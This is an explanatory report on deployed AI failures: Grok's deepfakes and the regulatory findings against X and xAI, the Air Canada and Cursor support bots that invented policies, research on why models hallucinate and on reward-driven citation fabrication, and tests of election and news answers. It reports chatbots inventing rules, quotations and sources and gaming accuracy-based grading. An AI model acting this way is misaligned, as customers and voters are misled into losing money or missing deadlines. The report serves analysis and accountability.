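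The companies' explanation that users chose innocuous words is also incomplete. It accounts for requests getting past a check on the text, but xAI says it also filtered outputs, and a finished picture looks the same whatever words produced it. Perhaps the output filter did not run on @Grok, its threshold was too high, or xAI did not count people in underwear as a violation. The commissioner's findings don't establish which. The staggered dates suggest, but don't prove, that xAI could configure its blocks separately for each version.

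The law scholar Vergnolle (2026) is more certain. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, she argues that the guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her evidence includes press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Poor coverage is unsurprising with so small a team, but the team's size is about as consistent with neglect as with a deliberate choice. Both companies told the commissioner that they never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people.

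### What the Canadian commissioner found

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January 2026 and published his findings on 11 June. He found that both companies had breached PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, because they did not have valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes and because a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate.

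In assessing consent, Dufresne first decided that a deepfake of an identifiable person is that person's information, even though what it depicts is false. He concluded that the companies needed express consent because such information is sensitive, somebody who posts a holiday photograph would not expect it to be used this way, and the possible harm includes sextortion and the loss of a job. The companies acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining express consent.

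On appropriateness, he accepted that an image generator serves a legitimate business interest. He did not accept this for a generator that makes sexualised deepfakes without consent, because the companies could have added stronger safeguards before launch at a comparable cost and still offered image editing.

The companies' privacy impact assessments, which were supposed to anticipate such harms, had gaps like those in the filters. X Corp. had assessed only Aurora, an earlier image model, and did not add Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after its release. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not @Grok, which it regarded as "an alternative means of access" to existing services. That is accurate for the data processing, but it omits the fact that @Grok publishes the picture to everyone who can see the thread.

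xAI's assessment did mention that people might use generated images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk given its existing safeguards. One of these was a limit on requests from people who were not logged in, so that abusers would need an account that xAI could ban. This is a sensible measure against a handful of persistent abusers. It does much less when a very large number of logged-in users each make a few pictures.

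X Corp. cited the December incident in its updated assessment as evidence that its response protocol worked. Dufresne disagreed because more than ten days passed between the start of the protocol and the first technical restrictions.

He recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could demonstrate that its safeguards were sufficient. They disputed his conclusions, said they were taking all reasonable steps, and refused. They agreed to his other recommendations:

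- a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new image tools
- an annual independent audit of all three versions, with statistics on how well the safeguards work
- evidence of regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards
- a progress report on user warnings and on assessments before release

The companies also promised quarterly reports with metrics. Dufresne still declared the complaints well-founded and unresolved, because the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked. BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) quotes him as saying of the suspension, "I can't force them to do it." In a news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for powers to issue fines and binding orders.

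### Britain and the European Union

Neither the main British investigation nor the main EU one has produced a decision. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content, had not issued a provisional finding, and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok on X from accounts and devices they controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

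British law also covers some versions of Grok less fully than others. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Standalone Grok. The Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures if users can share them with each other on the service, if they come from an internet search, or if they are pornographic, in which case the duty is to keep children from seeing them. Ofcom could therefore pursue what appeared on X but not the making of an illegal image in a private session, which xAI also could not measure. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has opened its own investigation into X and xAI. In July, the MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

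The EU case began on 26 January. The main question, set out in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still open when she wrote on 3 December.

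Independently of that case, the EU's AI Act has since 2 December banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers both purpose-built "nudify" apps and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, which could include a general chatbot. Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament believe Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework for it.

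### Are the users responsible?

X Corp. and xAI told Dufresne that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". The user does choose the victim and write the request, and since 6 February British law has made it an offence to create such an image or ask for one. The companies also argued that PIPEDA should not require them to get consent, because people use these tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

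Dufresne answered that the companies had developed, deployed and hosted the tool, and ran it as a business whatever the user's purpose. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the decision as a warning that developers may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse. The defence is weakest for @Grok, because xAI's own account posts the picture.

Suspending users is also a weak safeguard in practice, because it happens after the image exists and cannot keep up with thousands of images an hour. The company can be responsible even when users are guilty.

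### What strict filters would block

A filter strict enough to prevent these images might also refuse swimwear advertisements, medical illustrations and adults' pictures of themselves. A ban on minimal clothing would block far more harmless pictures than a ban on sexualised edits of identifiable people, which would wrongly block mainly edits of adults who consent. The definition of the banned category therefore probably matters more here than the threshold.

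There is little evidence on how often image filters refuse harmless requests, and the Canadian findings give no such rate for Grok. Tools that detect child abuse images give a rough indication of how imprecise image classifiers can be. The figures for OpenAI's new classifier imply that roughly half or more of the older tool's flags were false. The error can be much smaller for text, as Anthropic's self-harm test of Claude Opus 4.5 showed. Neither result shows how a filter on clothing edits would perform.

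A user whom the filter wrongly refuses loses only a picture, which supports a low threshold for refusing edits that undress real people. The European Parliament tried to avoid banning general tools. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the March position, under which the ban would not apply to systems with effective safety measures. xAI's subscription rule and the suspension that Dufresne wanted are both much less selective than a filter, because they also stop people from making harmless edits.

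## Air Canada and Cursor: support bots that invented company policy

Moderation classifiers and image filters look for harmful content, so they aren't designed to catch a false statement about a refund. To prevent such errors, companies rely mainly on retrieval, grounding checks and training models to answer "I don't know" when they lack the information. These safeguards are important in customer service, where a wrong answer about company rules can cost someone money. In 2022 an Air Canada bot gave a grieving customer the wrong refund rule, and in 2025 a support bot for the coding tool Cursor made up a rule about logging in.

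### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149), Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website that day and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower price if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

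This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an agent quoted a reduced fare of about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned when to apply. Moffatt paid full price for both flights and asked for the refund on 17 November, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the bot.

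Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took an $880 claim to the tribunal, an online body in British Columbia that handles claims of up to $5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He reasoned that the bot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

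Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. The customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule, but this didn't make the customer's reliance unreasonable, because Air Canada didn't explain why its web page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. Air Canada also cited the terms of its tariff, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

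Rivers awarded Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare, including taxes and charges. They should have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each.

A small-claims ruling like this does not bind other courts, and Air Canada's defence was thin. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not say how much care would have been enough. A company that had tested its bot thoroughly might have a better defence. Other courts seem unlikely to accept the argument that a company isn't responsible for its own bot.

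The decision does not establish what technology Air Canada used, although people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many support bots of that period chose from replies that staff had written in advance. If Air Canada's worked this way, a person probably wrote the wrong rule or forgot to update it, and comparing the bot's script with the web page would have revealed the mistake. The type of technology does not affect liability, because Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

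### Cursor's login rule

Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025, users found that it was logging them out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customers who contacted support got an email from "Sam" saying that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

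A user described the problem on Reddit and Hacker News, and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Nobody has published a count of the cancellations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* mentions them but gives no number, and Goldman received no reply to a request for comment.

Michael Truell, a Cursor cofounder, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* gives his fuller explanation, which was that Cursor had changed its software to make login sessions more secure and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. The cause appears to have been a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Cursor fixed the bug, refunded the developer who had raised the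 issue, and began labelling AI-written support emails.

When Sam replied, the company had not yet diagnosed the bug, so probably no help page contained the right answer. The bot should have said it didn't know and passed the question to an engineer. Instead it gave an explanation that sounded reasonable because many software companies limit the number of devices. Truell explained the logouts, but not why the bot invented a rule.

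The new labels address one complaint, that Cursor had let customers think Sam was a person, but they don't make the bot more accurate. They also may not reduce the company's liability much if other courts agree with Rivers that customers don't have to double-check what a company tells them. A customer who had bought a second subscription because of Sam's email would have had a claim similar to Moffatt's.

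### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known explanation. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The paper first shows that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors.

Their proof connects generating a statement with classifying one, which means judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be turned into a classifier: take the probability that the model assigns to a statement, and call the statement valid if the probability is above a cut-off. A model that is bad at this classification must also make mistakes when it writes. If the classifier's test consists half of valid statements and half of random errors, then

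error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses and |E| is the number of wrong ones. A birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so this term is only about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the text it learned from. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the classifier gets 10% of birthday claims wrong, a well-calibrated model will get at least about 19% of the birthday statements it writes wrong.

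A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would match its training text very poorly, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that pretraining naturally leads to errors, but that not every language model has to make them.

Whether a model gets a fact right depends partly on how often the fact appears in its training text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, and the capital of France because many pages mention it. Birthdays follow no pattern, and an ordinary person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The share of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, roughly one in five of the next birds will probably belong to a new species. Similarly,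 if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This bound also has correction terms that shrink as the number of training examples grows. They come to about one percentage point with a billion examples but about 12 with a million, which makes the guarantee much weaker. The theory also doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

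A young software company's login rules, like most people's birthdays, are hard for a language model to learn because few pages mention them and no general pattern determines them. The company can also change the rules after the model has finished training.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because of how the field grades them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right can then expect 0.05 points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

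A penalty for errors changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and abstaining earns 0, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% likely to be right can expect 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Answering and abstaining have the same expected score when p = L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

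| Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

The same calculation applies to a support bot. Suppose that, compared with passing the question to staff, a correct automatic answer saves the company $5 and a wrong one costs it $45 in refunds and lost customers. The penalty is then nine times the reward, so the bot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

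*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and declining scored zero, o4-mini would average about −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini about −0.05.

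One simple way to reduce hallucination is to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagree. In a test on four leading models from 2025, this lowered both the error rate and the accuracy of every model. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from 28% to 9%, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who cares about accuracy scores would therefore have a reason not to use the method.

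Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere. When they did this, the method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the method, telling the models the penalty didn't make them cautious enough. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

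### Is grading really the cause?

Kalai and colleagues show that standard tests reward guessing, but this doesn't prove that the tests cause models to guess. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats that causal claim as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that randomly assign different rewards during training. These experiments should measure hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the compatible but weaker claim that grading amplifies a baseline rate of hallucination that has other causes.

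*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Across 900 questions and 12 versions of openly available models, fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models, but not in base models. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply sources they didn't have. Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven", because the study never changed the reward.

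Other critics blame the transformer itself, the design behind most language models. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination is built into it. They say a transformer only continues patterns in text, has no internal representation of what it does or doesn't know, and "cannot decline to respond without external mechanisms". They report that a "Licensing Oracle" prevented all false answers in their tests. This outside program checks claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails.

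The oracle is good evidence that outside checks can work when a database covers the question. It is much weaker evidence that better incentives cannot help, and GPT-5-mini's results count against that claim. Without an outside checker, the model declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5%, and the share it answered correctly rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given when free to decline, so GPT-5-mini was reasonably good at choosing which questions to skip. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call this a learned pattern and not real knowledge of its own limits, but a customer would benefit either way.

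Some objections concern what counts as an error. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, on which the newer work builds, counts whatever is in the model's training text as fact and has no separate notion of truth. If an airline's documents contained an outdated refund rule, a model trained on them could repeat it without hallucinating in this sense, though the customer would lose as much money as if the model had invented the rule.

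Abstaining also has drawbacks. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows that, for some kinds of question, a system that must never be wrong may have to withhold a large share of the answers it could have given. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* describes an argument by Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, that frequent admissions of uncertainty could drive users away and that the proposed changes could greatly increase costs. This objection is stronger for a general chatbot than for a support bot, which can offer to pass the question to someone who knows the answer.

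### Checking an answer against its source

A support bot doesn't have to rely on what its model remembers. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer should come from the company's current documents, since such details vary between plans and change over time. A grounding check then tests whether it did. A typical system works like this:

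1. The system searches the company's documents and gives the model the passages that best match the question.
2. The model writes an answer.
3. The checker splits the answer into separate claims.
4. A language model or a smaller trained classifier judges whether the passages support each claim.
5. The checker calculates the share of claims with support. If the share is above a threshold, the system sends the answer. Otherwise it can rewrite the answer, decline to reply or pass the customer to staff.

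*GSAR* (2026) describes one tool, RAGAS, that scores the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and another, from the company Vectara, that gives a single verdict on the whole answer. A single verdict is simpler, but it doesn't show staff which sentence is wrong.

A grounding check, which compares a reply with its source text, could probably have caught Cursor's invented rule. If no source passage mentioned a limit on devices, the system could have held the email back. Air Canada's error should also have been detectable, because the page the bot linked to contradicted it.

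A grounded answer, as *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines it, can still be false if the system retrieves the wrong source. If the search finds an old policy page with a 90-day refund rule, an answer that repeats the rule passes the grounding check. A company can reduce this risk by deleting outdated pages from the bot's sources, but it can't do this if the bot searches the live web.

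An answer can also pass a check when only some of its claims are supported. Suppose a bot tells a customer that the airline offers bereavement fares, that there is a form for requesting them, and that customers can send it in after their trip. If the source supports the first two claims and contradicts the third, the answer scores 67% and passes a threshold of 60%, even though the false claim is the one that costs the customer money. A stricter rule would block any answer that contains a contradicted claim, but the checker's mistakes would then block more good answers. *GSAR* criticises a related weakness in existing checkers, which give a claim supported only by general knowledge the same weight as one supported by a verified value from a software tool.

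The checker may also make the same errors as the bot, especially if both are language models trained on similar text. Suppose a bot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the checker normally catches 95% of errors. If the checker's errors are independent of the bot's, two or three wrong answers will get through. But if 20 of the 50 come from an ambiguous sentence that the checker misreads in the same way, at least those 20 will get through.

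The experiment with repeated answers shows how large this effect can be, although it tested consistency rather than grounding. When a model checked its own two answers against each other, about a third of the original errors survived for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. A checker that works differently should help. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system from the software company FlowX and tests a method that matches values in an answer directly to the source and checks the arithmetic. This method should be good at finding a wrong price but would struggle with a wrongly worded condition.

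### How accurate the checkers are

The published figures are fairly modest. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have marked whether documents support a claim. Scores are given as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model used as a checker, averaged 77.6%, ranging from 60.2% to 90.0% across the datasets. A company therefore can't assume that a checker's average score will hold for its own documents.

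*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) concludes that current language models can detect some hallucinations but are still limited in their ability to locate the exact words that are wrong and correct them. Web search and longer reasoning helped somewhat, depending on the quality of the evidence and the ability of the model.

The usefulness of such a checker to a support desk depends on how often the bot is wrong. Suppose 50 of the bot's 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim, and the checker is right 77.6% of the time on both good and bad answers. It catches about 39 of the bad answers and misses 11, but it also flags about 213 good ones. Only 15% of its flags are correct, and staff would have to handle a quarter of all questions. That might still be worthwhile for a company that answers every email by hand, if its bot lets customers reach the staff. A company that adopted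 a bot to employ fewer people would be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging an answer, and more invented rules would then reach its customers.

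## Election and news answers: how often chatbots with web search are wrong

Unlike a support bot, which has its own set of documents, a general-purpose chatbot usually searches the open web, where outdated voting rules often stay online. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how often these chatbots give wrong answers about elections and the news. Their main failure rates range from 14% to 90%, largely because the groups defined failure differently.

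### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

The largest of these tests covered the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The firm Dewey Digital ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, published interim results in late October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. They used Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as questions. Some questions were about candidates in 63 close races, and others were about voting rules. The interim results drew on 151,872 answers. Gardner and Chambers (2026) put the final total at 312,734 in *Page Gardner and Tim Chambers Talk AI in the Midterms*.

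In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that fewer than half of these, 5.9% of all answers, could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were outdated or inaccurate, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of these questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%.

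De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran a second test in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They put voters' questions from ten states to six models with web search switched on, and graded the answers against reference answers they had compiled from official sources. They also failed answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. By this standard, 29% of the English answers failed, including 12% that were outdated or inaccurate. In Spanish, 45% failed, mostly because more of the answers were incomplete.

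OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions completely and accurately, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84%. The other four, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers asked each question only once, so the small differences among those four mean little.

The models did much better when a question contained a false claim about elections. They refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. Journalists had already debunked many of these claims, so the models had plenty of good pages to find, while a change to one state's ballot deadline gets far less coverage.

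### Developer interfaces and consumer apps

Researchers often test models through the developer interface (API), which lets them send thousands of questions automatically, but voters mostly use the apps and websites. De la Fuente and her co-authors used APIs for five of their six models. They warn that an API may lack the system prompt, content filters and election safeguards of the consumer app. Meta offered no comparable API, so they typed the questions into the Meta AI chatbot by hand, and they caution against comparing Meta's results directly with the others.

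In a 2024 test run through developer interfaces, experts rated half of the answers about elections from several models inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 made up a service that let Californians vote by text message, according to the Las Vegas Sun. A Meta spokesperson objected that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and not something the public would use to ask about elections. But some public chatbots ran on Llama 2, so voters could have received the same kind of answer through another company's product.

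A consumer app can also help users in ways that a test of the text alone doesn't measure. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a trial that Anthropic announced in February 2024, in which election questions to Claude triggered a pop-up linking to the voting site TurboVote. The pop-up gives voters a better source, though it doesn't correct a wrong answer. The app could also do worse than the API, for example if it runs a smaller model. To find out which performs better, a tester would have to send the same questions through both on the same day and publish both error rates.

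The consumer figure matters most around an election. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one sampled week were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share had passed 5% by Election Day. Any remaining errors therefore reached many more people as they were voting.

### News answers in 14 languages

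*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is the best-known study of news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source did not have).

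They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three products ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34% instead of 45%. All four products had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, from 18% to 22%.

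The study's design may have made sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people would add. That request may lead a chatbot to cite a page just because it names the broadcaster. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience and want regulators to act. This is a reason for some caution about borderline grades, but not about the plain errors, which anyone can check.

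Only the BBC's own results show a trend. In its first round, from December 2024, 51% of answers had a significant problem, compared with 37% about six months later. That drop is too large to be chance alone, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The comparison is imperfect because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. If paid versions are better, the real improvement was larger than the figures suggest.

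The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a repeat in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

### Where a web search goes wrong

A chatbot with web search has to decide to search, find a good and current page, read it correctly, reconcile it with other pages and cite it for the right claim. If each of the five steps independently worked 95% of the time, about 77% of answers would have no faults. The two studies include examples of failure at every step.

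The page a chatbot relies on is often out of date. Arizona voters whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file can fix the problem after Election Day. The state used to allow five business days in federal elections, but a temporary law shortened this to five calendar days for 2026. Five of the six models in the June test still gave the old rule. A voter who followed it would have thought the deadline was Tuesday 10 November instead of Sunday 8 November. Because nearly all the models made the same mistake, de la Fuente and colleagues blame the lack of easy-to-find current information more than any one model.

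Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested six chatbots with addresses in every US county for the *Washington Post*. The chatbots often got races and candidates wrong because they cited inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to receive election information from trusted partners, but this did not prevent significant errors.

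A chatbot can also find the right page and misread it. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked Gemini how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, it answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". But according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for the two countries' failure to stop fentanyl trafficking.

When sources conflict, the chatbot has to work out which is newer or more reliable. The question of how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake produced more answers with significant problems of accuracy or context than almost any other, probably because reports from different days gave different totals. Yle's journalists noticed that the assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. Copilot contradicted itself in two lines, telling the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was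 the current Pope and that he had died on 21 April.

Some citations don't support the claim beside them. Perplexity gave the BBC three quotations, with links, about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham. Two appear to be invented, and the third is a reworded version of what a union leader had said. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Answers with more links aren't necessarily more accurate. In the June voting test, Gemini cited about three times as many sources as GPT-5.5 and was slightly less accurate.

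Finally, the model may answer without searching. In the June test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete and accurate, and among the Spanish answers without citations, fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the models had probably skipped the search, but that may not fully explain the result, since some models could be both less accurate and less likely to cite sources.

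A grounding check could catch the fentanyl error and the invented quotations. It would pass the old Arizona deadline if the retrieved page contained it. It would also pass many incomplete answers, because everything in them is true. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits from an ID on the ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. The models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers when asked directly about this rule, but in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, so voters who didn't know to ask about the rule were unlikely to learn of the signature check.

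### Why the error rates differ so much

A third test, by the company Forum AI, produced the most alarming figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Each group's rate depends heavily on which standard it applies to the same set of answers:

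| Test | Broader standard | Narrower standard |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 (English) | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% outdated or inaccurate |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% contained a factual error |
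| BBC and EBU, May–June 2025 | 45% had any significant problem | 20% had a significant accuracy problem |

The 13.9% and 12% in the first two rows both count outdated or inaccurate answers about voting, but they aren't comparable and could be close by coincidence. De la Fuente and her co-authors deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where they expected more errors. The nonprofit used popular searches and a different set of products.

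Results also vary by question within a single study. Leaving sourcing aside, the BBC and EBU graders found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A study with more questions like the World Cup one would have reported a much lower rate for the same chatbots.

These figures are mainly useful for comparing products within one test, or the same product over time if the questions and grading stay the same. None of them is the chance that a particular person gets a wrong answer.

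### How often chatbots decline to answer

An error rate also depends on how many questions the chatbot declines to answer. The BBC and EBU left refusals out of their calculations, which made almost no difference because the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%). In the BBC's first round, they had refused 3%.

NewsGuard, which tests chatbots on false claims in the news, recorded a much larger change. The BBC and EBU cite its finding that chatbots declined to respond 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, as they adopted web search. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the share of responses repeating false claims rose from 18% to 35% over the same year.

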